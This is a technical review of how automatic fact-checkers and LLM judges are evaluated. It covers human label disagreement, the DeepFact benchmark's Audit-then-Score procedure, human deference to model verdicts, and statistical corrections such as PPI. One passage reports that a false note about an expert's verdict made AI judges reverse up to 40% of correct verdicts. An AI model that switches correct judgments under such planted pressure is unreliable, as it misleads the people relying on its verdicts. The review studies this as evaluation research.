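Agreement was lowest on political claims, although the annotators had fact-checking experience. Wilde and colleagues recorded the annotators' reasons and found that most disagreements were about how strict to be, not about the facts. For example, one claim was that most countries openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two people can read the same government statements and still disagree about whether they justify "most". A senior expert settled these cases.

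When people disagree this much, a checker can match them without being very reliable. In the health study, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with each doctor on about 69.5% of the correctness judgments, nearly the same rate at which the doctors agreed with each other. Jung and colleagues conclude that it can reliably stand in for a human annotator, which may be true, but replacing one doctor with another would also change nearly a third of the verdicts. The labels that the third doctor helped settle are a better standard, and against those the model had a macro F1 of 0.84.

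High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels either. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling errors into those caused by difficult items, by an annotator's lasting habits or lack of knowledge, and by temporary lapses, such as those from tiredness. Adding annotators helps with lapses and individual habits, but not when an item is difficult in a way that misleads everyone.

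Chew and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other. The chance of an error varied more between items than between annotators, and ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error. That ratio is probably too high, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the labels themselves. They also defined an error as a departure from the consensus, so they could not detect mistakes that all the annotators made.

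In fact-checking, such mistakes can come from shared evidence. JSFactCheckBench's three annotators saw the same ten pages, so an outdated government page could lead all of them to the same wrong verdict. Experts can also accept a claim that sounds right. For NewsBench, a senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had marked true but the AI judge had marked false. In 60% of them, the AI judge was right or had found a real problem with the claim. One answer included the claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

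Wilde and colleagues do not separate clear mistakes from debatable cases, so fewer than 60% of those labels may have been wrong. Measuring annotators' accuracy requires claims whose correct verdict is already known. DeepFact, a benchmark for research reports, hides such claims among those its experts check.

### Factcheck-Bench, FELM and ExpertQA

Three sets from 2023 are older sources of human labels, but they differ in what a single label covers.

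| Set | Size | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|
| Factcheck-Bench | 94 answers with 678 claims | One claim |
| FELM, world-knowledge part | 532 segments | Roughly one sentence |
| ExpertQA | 2,177 questions | Usually one sentence |

Wang and colleagues labeled claims rather than whole sentences because FELM's results suggested that checkers find errors better in claims. Ten researchers, from master's students to professors, worked in pairs. They found 159 false claims and 30 that they could not settle even after searching by hand. Many of those 30 concerned specialist science or private details about a person or company.

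Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for bad answers, so these numbers are not an estimate of ChatGPT's normal error rate. Some of the answers contained mistakes that users had posted on Twitter or that the researchers had provoked with questions written for the purpose. For the rest, the researchers ran an automatic version of FActScore and kept only answers in which it found support for less than a fifth of the claims. When people labelled 55 of these answers, they found problems in only about 24. The automatic checker had rejected more than four fifths of the claims in each of the others, even though people found nothing wrong with them.

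FELM's annotators labelled each segment true or false but did not correct the errors. A checker can therefore be marked right on a false segment even if it rejected a true detail and missed the false one.

*ExpertQA* (2023) has the same weakness, as it reports that most of its claims are sentences that may contain several pieces of information. Its strength is that specialists in fields such as medicine and law drew the questions from their own work or curiosity. Some of its labels are subjective, and experts in the same field can disagree on them.

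*OpenFactCheck* (2024) combines Factcheck-Bench and part of FELM with two other labelled sets to compare checkers. The combined set is called FactBench, a name it shares with a different benchmark made up of chatbot users' prompts. Some of its labels apply to single claims, some to segments and some to whole answers, so a checker that judges single claims well can still do badly on whole answers, where false rejections add up.

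## Expert mistakes and labels that can be revised

Specialists can make many mistakes even when they check claims in their own field. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked doctoral students to check claims in research reports on subjects the students had published on. The researchers included some hidden test claims whose correct verdicts they already knew, and the students judged only 60.8% of these correctly. After reviewing verdicts and evidence from automatic checkers, the students judged 90.9% correctly.

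Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are better at settling disputes than at labelling claims alone, and that a benchmark should let checkers challenge its labels.

### Who checked what

The reports came from three "deep research" systems, one from OpenAI, one from Google and one built on the open model Qwen. Each student wrote six research questions in an area where they had published a first-author paper, then picked the three resulting reports they felt most confident checking, one from each system. The test set contains 15 reports, so there were probably only five students. Their fields were control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management.

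A report can contain hundreds of claims, and a hard claim can take hours to check. Huang and colleagues therefore sampled about 40 sentences per report, favouring those central to its argument and those that a simple automatic checker had flagged as unsupported. They judged each sentence as a whole and failed it if any part was unsupported.

Only one student checked each report. In a pilot, annotators from even a slightly different field were slower, made more errors, and often deferred to the main annotator. Adding them raised agreement but did not necessarily make the labels more accurate.

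### How the hidden test claims were made

Huang and colleagues mixed 143 hidden test claims into the students' work. The students knew about the tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

To make 120 false claims, the researchers altered real sentences from the reports, imitating errors that deep research systems had made in the pilot. In one sentence about antibiotic resistance in soil, they swapped two citations, so that each finding was attributed to the wrong paper. In another, they changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. In a third, they changed persistence from one of the factors behind language learners' listening scores to the primary factor. This method takes little work because the researchers only need to confirm that their change made the sentence false.

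For the 23 true claims, they chose narrow statements with a citation. A language model and then a person confirmed that the cited source supported each one.

After the students saw all the hidden test claims and learned how the researchers had made them, they agreed with 99.3% of the verdicts. This is reassuring, but it is much easier to agree that a sentence is false after someone has pointed out the change.

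### What 60.8% measures

Of the 143 claims, 120 were false, so marking every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%. The students got 87 right. If they accepted all 23 true claims, they caught 64 of the 120 planted errors, or 53%. If they wrongly rejected some true claims, they caught more errors, but at most 87, so they missed between 27% and 47% of the planted errors.

That is a high rate for motivated specialists, but it measures how often they accepted planted errors much more than their general accuracy. Among the test sentences that nobody had altered, 27% were unsupported. On a set with that share of errors, a student who accepted every true claim and caught 53% of the false ones would score

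$$0.73 + 0.27 \times 0.53 \approx 87\%$$

Huang and colleagues do not give the students' accuracy on true and false claims separately, though this would have been more informative than the overall figure. Planted errors may also be harder to notice than natural ones. For example, a sentence with swapped citations still contains two real papers and two real findings, so a reader has to open the papers to see the problem.

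The 27% is not an error rate for deep research systems either, since the sampling favoured sentences that were likely to be wrong.

### Audit-then-Score, step by step

In an ordinary benchmark, a checker loses a point whenever it disagrees with a label, even if the label is wrong. Huang and colleagues propose a procedure called Audit-then-Score, in which the checker can dispute the label first:

1. The checker judges every claim in the current version of the benchmark.
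2. If its verdict differs from the stored label, it submits its verdict with a written justification and evidence.
3. An auditor, who may be an expert or another model, compares this with the stored justification and accepts the change if the new evidence or reasoning is stronger.
4. The accepted changes go into a new version of the benchmark.
5. Only then does the checker receive a score, based on the new labels.

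The students' original labels were the first version. They then acted as auditors for three rounds, each with a stronger checker. Huang and colleagues built the DeepFact-Eval checker themselves.

| Round | Checker under review | Students' accuracy on hidden test claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
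| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | about 86% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The paper also breaks down how the students responded to a checker. The published shares match the first audit round, and they convert into these numbers of hidden test claims:

| Student at first | Checker | Student after the audit | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 64 | 44.8% |
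| wrong | right | right | 32 | 22.4% |
| right | wrong | right | 19 | 13.3% |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 16 | 11.2% |
| wrong | right | wrong | 8 | 5.6% |
| right | wrong | wrong | 4 | 2.8% |

The checker could mislead the students only on the 23 claims that they had judged correctly and it had not. They gave up the right answer on four of these, which is 17% of the 23 and 2.8% of all claims. When the checker was right and the students were wrong, they adopted its verdict on 32 of 40 claims. Accuracy rose mainly because this second case was more common than the first.

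The procedure sends only disagreements to the auditor, so it corrected none of the 16 claims on which the label and the checker were both wrong. Such errors stay in the benchmark until a better checker disagrees with the label.

The study had no comparison group that rechecked the claims without help, so some of the improvement could come from checking the claims a second, third and fourth time. However, a gain of almost 20 points in one round seems too large for that alone.

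Auditing every dispute may not be necessary. Huang and colleagues calculated that if the students had audited a random three quarters of the disputes in each round, accuracy would have reached 89.5% by the third round. Auditing half would have brought it to 85.3%. They also tried accepting a change only if a model auditor agreed with the student. This raised accuracy from 86% to 88% in the second round but lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third.

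### The cost of the labels

The full benchmark, DeepFact-Bench, has 944 claims. It includes 323 from computer science reports, which the team labelled in-house and uses for development instead of testing. The work took more than 400 expert-hours, or about 25 minutes per claim. At the students' average pay of $30 an hour, each claim would cost nearly $13.

The three audit rounds together took about a third of the expert time. The number of disputed claims fell each round, and so did the time spent on each one. In the last two rounds, the students spent less than a third as long on each claim as they had originally. By then they knew the reports and had evidence in front of them, which probably explains most of the difference. But they would also have worked faster if they had begun to trust the checker more and examine its evidence less.

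Huang and colleagues plan to use mainly models as auditors, with periodic checks by experts. In their tests on the hidden claims, a model that reviewed another model's verdicts always scored higher than the reviewed model had alone. However, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found in *Grounded but Not Immune* that a false note about an expert's earlier verdict could make AI judges reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, even though the judges could gather evidence themselves.

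### DeepFact-Eval against older checkers

DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report to work out what a sentence means, then writes several search queries. It summarises the documents it finds and asks follow-up questions about each one to recover details the summary left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches once more before giving a verdict and a justification. A cheaper version checks five or ten related claims together, using the same documents.

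The table compares checkers, all using GPT-4.1, on the 621 test claims. The share of unsupported sentences each checker caught is calculated from its published precision and recall, which imply that about 61% of the sentences were supported.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported sentences accepted | Unsupported sentences caught | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 77% | negligible |
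| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51.2% | 62% | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 80% | negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | 59% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 23% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims together | 76.3% | 89.0% | 57% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, five claims together | 77.9% | 88.2% | 62% | $0.30 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 77% | $1.16 |

SmolAgents was 68.8% accurate and cost $0.62 per claim. The table omits it because its published precision and recall are consistent with that accuracy only if they were calculated for the unsupported sentences, which the other checkers' figures were not.

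Labeling every sentence as supported would give an accuracy of about 60%, higher than any of the four older pipelines. VeriScore and SAFE rejected most of the true sentences. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the pipelines' reliance on short search snippets, since the evidence for a research claim is often spread over a whole paper. The older pipelines also split each sentence into small parts and judged them separately, so their false rejections added up.

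GPT-Researcher, a general research tool that Huang and colleagues adapted for checking, had the opposite problem. It accepted almost everything, including about three quarters of the unsupported sentences.

Checking claims in groups reduces the cost of DeepFact-Eval by 74% to 82%. For a report with 300 claims, groups of ten would lower the price from about $350 to $63. Almost all of the lost accuracy, which Huang and colleagues describe as minor, comes from accepting unsupported sentences. DeepFact-Eval caught only 57% of these when it checked claims in groups of ten, compared with 77% when it checked them one at a time, so grouping is a much worse choice for finding errors.

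With GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval's accuracy rose to 87.2%.

### A checker that helped revise its own test

DeepFact-Eval proposed changes to the labels in two of the three audit rounds, and Huang and colleagues then scored it on the revised labels. If it wrongly called a sentence supported and the student accepted that verdict, the final label would count DeepFact-Eval's mistake as correct and mark a competing system wrong for giving the right verdict.

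The older pipelines had no chance to dispute any labels. Under Audit-then-Score, an auditor should have reviewed their disagreements with the labels before they were scored. Huang and colleagues skipped this step because no other checker beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden test claims. Their abstract, published at the ACL conference in July 2026, describes the comparison as a test on a frozen release. But they froze the labels after DeepFact-Eval's revisions, so the checkers were all scored against the same labels but had not had the same chance to influence them.

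In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), annotators and GPT-5 looked for errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers then reviewed 834 passages, nearly all of them disputed. When Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 again with the same prompt, its precision and recall were both lower than in the original run. Nobody had reviewed the errors that only the new run reported, so some that counted as false alarms may have been real.

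Wrong labels would have to be fairly common to explain DeepFact-Eval's whole lead. It beat GPT-Researcher by 14.3 points, or about 89 claims. Where the two disagree, correcting a label that wrongly favours DeepFact-Eval narrows the gap by two claims, because DeepFact-Eval loses one and GPT-Researcher gains one. Erasing the lead would therefore take about 45 such labels, or 9% of the 478 outside the hidden test claims. DeepFact-Eval also did best on the hidden test claims, whose correct verdicts did not depend on its revisions. It probably deserves first place, but its lead may be smaller than published.

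As a precaution, Huang and colleagues did not tell the students how good each checker was, and warned them that both the checkers and their own labels contained mistakes. About a month after the last round, the students labelled the ordinary claims again and gave the same verdict on 92.7%. But they could still see all the checkers' verdicts, so this figure measures how consistent the students were under the same influence.

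The researchers also resampled whole reports 20,000 times to see how much the results depended on the choice of reports. DeepFact-Eval's lead over GPT-Researcher had a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 23 points. This interval accounts for chance differences between reports but not for labels that favour one checker.

For later versions, they plan to publish a record of every accepted change and keep testing auditors with hidden claims. Experts will review the benchmark again whenever models have changed more than about 5% of its verdicts. Having experts who had never seen a checker's verdict label a random sample of the claims would test the circularity more directly.

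### How much people defer to a machine

People who see a machine's suggestion before they decide often adopt it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowdworkers to mark the themes in 200 quotations from community discussions. GPT-4 scored an F1 of 0.47 against the majority labels of people who had worked alone, and 0.79 against those of a different group who had seen its suggestions first. GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases, so its score was higher only because the second group's labels were closer to them. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster.

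Experts can also defer to a model's suggestions. *The LLM Effect* (2024) found that expert annotators' labels agreed with a model's 43.9% of the time without its suggestions and 71.5% of the time with them. Choosing themes is a subjective task, though, and people probably defer less when they can look up the answer.

Experts may also accept a checker's wrong verdict on a research claim because rejecting it can mean reading another paper, while accepting it takes one click. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work.

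The form of the evidence may also matter. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), compared with having only the source document, people relied more on an AI's answers when they saw a model's explanation and less when they saw passages retrieved from the document. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found, in an experiment with 208 crowdworkers, that people who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the underlying evidence. Audit-then-Score gives auditors the checker's written justification, so it might work better if they saw the relevant passages first.

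A person and a checker can also make the same mistake. In a small study, *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), an automatic checker recognised 12 of 29 misleading claims and the participants recognised 15. Each accepted most of the rest as verified. An auditor who sees only disagreements would never review a claim that both had accepted.

The DeepFact students kept their correct answer on 19 of the 23 claims where the checker was wrong, so they did not accept all of the checker's verdicts. But because most hidden test claims were false, the study mainly tests whether a checker can persuade experts to accept a false claim. At most 23 claims could test whether it can persuade them to reject a true one.

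### Label errors in existing benchmarks

Huang and colleagues also ran DeepFact-Eval on three older datasets and reviewed the cases where it disagreed with their labels. One of these datasets, SciFact, tests scientific claims against paper abstracts.

| Set | Claims tested | Disagreements | Result of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 188 | 29 | In 12 cases, the supplied abstract did not justify the label. Experts could settle 10 of the other 17 and sided with DeepFact-Eval in 4. |
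| Factcheck-Bench | 200 | 36 | The researchers attributed 32 to doubtful labels or ambiguous claims. |
| ExpertQA | 200 | 90 | 14 were not checkable. Experts reviewed 30 of the others and sided with DeepFact-Eval in 28. |

Some of the labels are wrong. SciFact labels as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The study behind the label found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but a rare mutation was more frequent among the patients, and other research has linked it to the disease. ExpertQA marks as correct a sentence saying that in-memory databases do not save data to disk, although many do.

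The corrected scores are less convincing. Huang and colleagues estimate that DeepFact-Eval's real accuracy on SciFact is 94.7%, up from 84.6%. The estimate counts all 12 cases with inadequate evidence as correct for DeepFact-Eval, but an abstract that fails to prove a label does not prove the opposite. It also assumes that the experts would have sided with DeepFact-Eval on 40% of the cases they could not settle. Adding only the four cases in which the experts did side with DeepFact-Eval raises its accuracy to 86.7%.

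On Factcheck-Bench, the estimate rises from 82% to 93%, which would mean the labels were at fault in 22 of the 36 disagreements. The paper's appendix attributes 32 of the disagreements to the labels, which would raise the estimate to 98%. The researchers judged these cases themselves, and some of the 32 were subjective claims on which neither verdict is clearly right. The ExpertQA reviewers did not know which verdict was DeepFact-Eval's, but they could use language models, which may make the same mistakes as the checker.

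All three reviews also covered only disagreements. They could raise DeepFact-Eval's score but never lower it, because nobody looked for claims on which the checker and the label were both wrong.

An independent review supports the doubts about ExpertQA. Seo and colleagues re-examined 100 of its examples, half of which were labeled "not attributable", meaning that the supplied document did not support the statement. After they corrected labels and removed 14 ambiguous examples, only 29 of the remaining 86 had that label. In SciFact, they found one ambiguous example out of 90. The corrected labels can be debatable too, because two reviewers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the disputed examples across all the datasets.

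Label errors can be even more common outside fact-checking. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) re-examined 375 items from two datasets that test whether models can translate sentences into formal logic, and found errors in about 42% of the items. Leading models scored 11 to 23 points higher on the corrected versions.

Annotators often miss errors in long answers. In the medical study, Cecil and Freedman found that a single annotator caught only about 20% of the errors in the final labels, while GPT-5 caught 71% to 80%, depending on whether medical experts or fact-checkers had settled the disputes. They also gave medical experts some passages from MedExpert, an existing set of chatbot answers with expert labels. The experts judged that 78% of the passages that GPT-5 had flagged but MedExpert's annotators had not contained an error. Some of these errors were trivial or outside MedExpert's intended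 scope, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis.

When annotators miss errors like these, a good checker can look inaccurate. When Cecil and Freedman used only the labels on which all the first annotators agreed, six passages counted as wrong and GPT-5's precision was 2%. With the reviewed labels, its precision was 90%. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the reviewers had read GPT-5's comments before they made their final decisions.

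## Estimating a model's error rate from a few human labels

A checker that is more accurate on individual claims can still give a worse estimate of a model's score. Min and colleagues found this when they tested automatic replacements for FActScore's human labelling. Their two best checkers both used passages from Wikipedia. The first prompted ChatGPT to judge whether each claim was true. The second prompted a small LLaMA model to do the same, then hid each word of the claim in turn and tested how well Wikipedia's text predicted the hidden word. This second checker accepted a claim only if the claim passed both tests.

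F1 in this table measures how well each checker found unsupported claims.

| Biographies by | Human score | ChatGPT checker, score | ChatGPT checker, F1 | LLaMA checker, score | LLaMA checker, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 47.6% | 87.5% | 41.1% | 83.2% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 65.1% | 80.2% | 58.7% | 70.5% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 72.3% | 65.8% | 61.6% | 53.3% |

The ChatGPT checker had a higher F1 than the LLaMA checker for all three systems, but its scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT were further from the human scores. The published figures imply that, in ChatGPT's biographies, the ChatGPT checker wrongly accepted about 11% of all claims and wrongly rejected about 4%, so its score was about 7 points too high. The LLaMA checker made more mistakes, but it wrongly accepted about 12% and wrongly rejected about 12%, so the errors cancelled out.

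Labeling claims by coin flip can still produce an overall score close to the human one. It would give every model an expected score of 50%, which is 7.5 points from the human score for InstructGPT and 8.3 points from the one for ChatGPT. Without the word-hiding test, the LLaMA checker missed those human scores by 14.1 and 17.1 points respectively, although it was much better than a coin flip at finding unsupported claims.

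Min and colleagues report that their estimator's error is below 2%, but this requires choosing the better checker for each system. The LLaMA checker's estimate for PerplexityAI was almost ten points too low. Someone testing a new model would not know which checker to choose without labelling some of the model's claims by hand.

### Solving backwards for the true score

Whether the errors cancel also depends on how accurate the tested model is. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If 90% of a model's claims are true, the checker accepts

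$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.30 \times 0.10 = 88.5\%$$

of them. A model with 70% true claims would score 75.5%, which is too high, and a model with no false claims at all would score only 95%. The errors cancel exactly at about 85.7%.

Write *θ* for the true share, *s* for the share of true claims the checker accepts, *f* for the share of false claims it accepts, and *p* for the score it gives. Then

$$p = s\theta + f(1-\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

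With the numbers above, (0.885 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30) gives back 90%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

The checker's errors also shrink the measured differences between models. A model with 95% true claims would score 91.75%, so its true lead of 5 points over the first model would appear as 3.25 points. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by *s* − *f*, here 0.65. Dividing by *s* − *f* recovers the true gap, but it also enlarges any error in *p* by about half.

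Estimating *s* and *f* can take a surprising number of human labels. If people label 200 random claims and 20 are false, the 95% margin of error for *f* is about 20 points. The margin for *s* is only about 3 points, but it matters more because most claims are true. Together they give the corrected score a margin of about 5.4 points. Reporting the share of the 200 claims that people found true, without using the checker, would give a smaller margin of 4.2 points.

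Lee and colleagues compared the correction with human labels alone for seven models judging pairs of chatbot answers, and the labels alone were more precise for all seven. The correction did better on AlpacaEval, another test of chatbot answers. If 90% of a tested model's claims are true, a checker would need to judge about 93% of both the true and the false claims correctly before the correction became more precise than the labels alone.

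The advantage is that *s* and *f* might be reusable. If they stay the same across models, one set of labels can correct the scores of many models, even if some make far more mistakes than others.

### When error rates differ between models

A checker's error rates often differ from one model to another. The FActScore figures imply that the ChatGPT-based checker accepted about 16% of InstructGPT's false claims but about 26% of ChatGPT's. Correcting ChatGPT's score with the error rates from InstructGPT's biographies would move it from 65.1% to about 66%, further from the human score of 58.3%. These rates are approximate because they combine F1 scores, which used claims that people had corrected, with totals, which used claims straight from a model.

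If the checker's error rates differ between models, the ranking can reverse. Suppose 90% of model A's claims are true and 92% of model B's are, but B writes about more obscure subjects, so the checker accepts only 92% of B's true claims, compared with 95% of A's. It accepts 30% of the false claims from both. Overall, it accepts 88.5% of A's claims and 87.0% of B's, so A ranks higher even though B is more accurate.

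| | Model A | Model B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 90.0% | 92.0% | +2.0 |
| Checker's score | 88.5% | 87.0% | −1.5 |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 90.0% | 87.8% | −2.2 |

The correction makes the wrong result look clearer. A three-point change in the false rejection rate is enough to do this because it affects the 92% of B's claims that are true. The same change in the false acceptance rate would move B's score by only about a quarter of a point.

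Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger reversal with biology exam questions. Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind (95% confidence interval 19 to 49). The judge could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones: *s* − *f* was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. The judge was far worse than the checker in the example, so dividing by *s* − *f* magnified the error far more.

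Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's *s* − *f* and the difference between these values, with confidence intervals.

Shared error rates can mislead even when models pass that test. On mathematics questions, the difference in *s* − *f* could have been due to chance, and the models' real accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

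### Claims from the same answer

Treating each claim as an independent test makes confidence intervals too narrow. If a model confuses a botanist with someone else of the same name, it may get the university, the medal and the year of birth all wrong. A second false claim in that answer adds less information than a false claim in another answer.

The within-answer correlation *ρ* measures this. It is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if every answer is entirely true or entirely false. With *m* claims per answer, the variance of the score grows by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

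$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

For 100 answers with 30 claims each and a correlation of 0.1, *D* is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. The 3,000 claims therefore carry about as much information as 770 independent ones. At 90% precision, the margin of error is 2.1 points instead of 1.1, even if every verdict is correct.

The correlation varies with the question set. A beta-binomial model, in which each answer has its own error rate, fits the shares of flawless answers in WildHallucinations when the correlation is about 0.04 to 0.06, though these shares cover only the entities that all of the top five models answered for. In FActScore's biographies, ChatGPT's precision falls from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure. If it falls in equal steps across the five levels of fame, this alone would produce a correlation of about 0.2.

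So it is usually better to label a few claims from many answers than every claim from a few answers. These are four ways to spend 900 labels, at 90% precision and a correlation of 0.1:

| Answers | Claims labelled in each | Equivalent independent claims | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 231 | ±3.9 points |
| 90 | 10 | 474 | ±2.7 points |
| 300 | 3 | 750 | ±2.1 points |
| 900 | 1 | 900 | ±2.0 points |

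Going from three claims per answer to one hardly helps, and it costs more if the annotator has to read each answer and find sources first. If this preparation costs *c<sub>a</sub>* per answer and each claim costs *c<sub>c</sub>*, the most efficient number of claims per answer is

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_a}{c_c}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

If each answer takes ten minutes to prepare and each claim takes three minutes to label, and the correlation between claims in the same answer is 0.1, the best number to label is five or six claims per answer. Labelling the same number in every answer also suits FActScore, which weights all answers equally. To estimate the share of true claims across all answers, the labels from longer answers would need more weight.

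A simple way to calculate a suitable interval is to resample whole answers with all their claims many times and measure how much the score varies. Min and colleagues did something similar by drawing 100 random subsets of 40, 100 and 200 people from a list of 500. The ranking of 12 models and a set of human-written biographies mostly stayed the same. This tests how much the choice of people affects the ranking, but it can't reveal the checker's errors, because the same checker scored every subset.

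A comparison of two models should resample the questions and use both models' scores on each question drawn, as Fiedler does. A hard question tends to lower both scores, so part of the chance variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the checker's total without estimating its error rates separately. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) classes it with the methods that do not model the judge's behaviour. It starts with the checker's average over all claims and adds the average difference between the human and automatic verdicts on a random sample. Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, include it in their software library GLIDE. Written with averages, the estimate is

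$$\hat\theta = \bar f_{\text{all}} + (\bar Y - \bar f_{\text{sample}})$$

The first term is the share of the large set of claims that the checker accepts. The bracket is the share of the sample that people find true, minus the share of the sample that the checker accepts. (The *f* in this formula stands for the checker's verdicts, not for the false acceptance rate above.)

Suppose the checker accepts 88.5% of a very large set of claims, and people label 200 more claims from the same model:

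| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True according to people | 172 | 10 | 182 |
| False according to people | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Total | 178 | 22 | 200 |

People labeled four more claims true than the checker did, a difference of 2% of the sample. The corrected score is 88.5% + 2% = 90.5%.

The margin of error is 3.9 points, hardly better than the 4.0 from the 200 human labels alone. The basic formula trusts the checker too much. A tuned version called PPI++ starts from the human average instead and uses only part of the checker's information:

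$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{all}} - \bar f_{\text{sample}})$$

In the sample, people accepted 91% of claims and the checker accepted 89%, slightly above its overall rate of 88.5%. The sample was therefore probably a little easier than average. The best *λ* is about 0.51, which lowers the estimated human acceptance rate from 91% to 90.7% and the margin of error to 3.3 points. If the checker's verdicts were unrelated to the human labels, *λ* would be near zero and the estimate would be just the human average.

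*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. For the checker that accepts 95% of true claims and 30% of false ones, its formulas give the number of labels needed for a margin of 2 points at 90% precision, assuming independent claims and unlimited automatic verdicts.

| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 860 |
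| Correction with *s* and *f* | 1,450 |
| PPI | 720 |
| PPI++ | 540 |

In the example, the checker has a correlation of about 0.61 with the truth, and the tuned version saves over a third of the labels. A better checker can save more. In a simulation by Martinon and colleagues, 500 human labels and 1,000 automatic ones were worth about 1,100 human labels when the automatic labels had a correlation of 0.9 with the human ones. At a correlation of 0.1, they were worth only the original 500.

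Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other chatbots, with two OpenAI models as judges. They used 10% of the votes, or 41 to 49 per pairing, for the correction. Across 1,000 random splits of the votes, the 90% confidence intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with the error-rate correction. Without correction, the interval missed the human result in every split for three of the six combinations of judge and pairing.

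PPI generally needs new human labels for each model, unlike the error-rate correction. Labels from an earlier model can be misleading because PPI's correction depends on both how many of the claims are false and how the checker treats them. PPI also treats the human verdicts as correct, although Chew and colleagues point out that these are measurements with their own errors.

None of these studies tested its correction on single claims from long answers. The formulas apply to any yes-or-no verdict, but intervals for factuality scores should also allow for clustering. Martinon and colleagues suggest at least 50 human labels for the usual intervals and resampling methods for smaller samples. Fifty seems too few for an accurate model, because at 95% precision the sample would contain only two or three false claims, and one or two more or fewer by chance would change the result considerably.

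### Which claims to label

A team with few labels might prefer to spend them on the claims the checker rejected, where mistakes are easier to find. But then nobody learns how many accepted claims are false, as happened in the review of WildHallucinations. A better plan samples both groups and weights the results by the groups' sizes:

$$\hat\theta = w_A t_A + w_R t_R$$

Here *w<sub>A</sub>* and *w<sub>R</sub>* are the shares of claims the checker accepted and rejected, and *t<sub>A</sub>* and *t<sub>R</sub>* are the shares of each group that people find true. This is stratified sampling, with the checker used to help choose the claims and only human verdicts used to estimate how many in each group are true.

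In the running example, the checker accepts 88.5% of claims, of which 96.6% are true. It rejects 11.5%, of which 39% are true. If the labels are split between these two groups in proportion to their size, 540 are enough for a margin of 2 points. PPI++ needs the same number because the two methods use the same information when the checker only answers yes or no.

Fewer labels are needed if groups with more mixed verdicts get more than their proportional share. The best share for each group is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its verdicts, a rule called Neyman allocation. Here, the rule gives 74% of the labels to accepted claims and 26% to rejected ones, which reduces the number needed to 450. An even split needs about 550, so the exact proportions matter little. But giving 90% of the labels to rejected claims would require about 2,500, nearly three times as many as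 a random sample without any checker.

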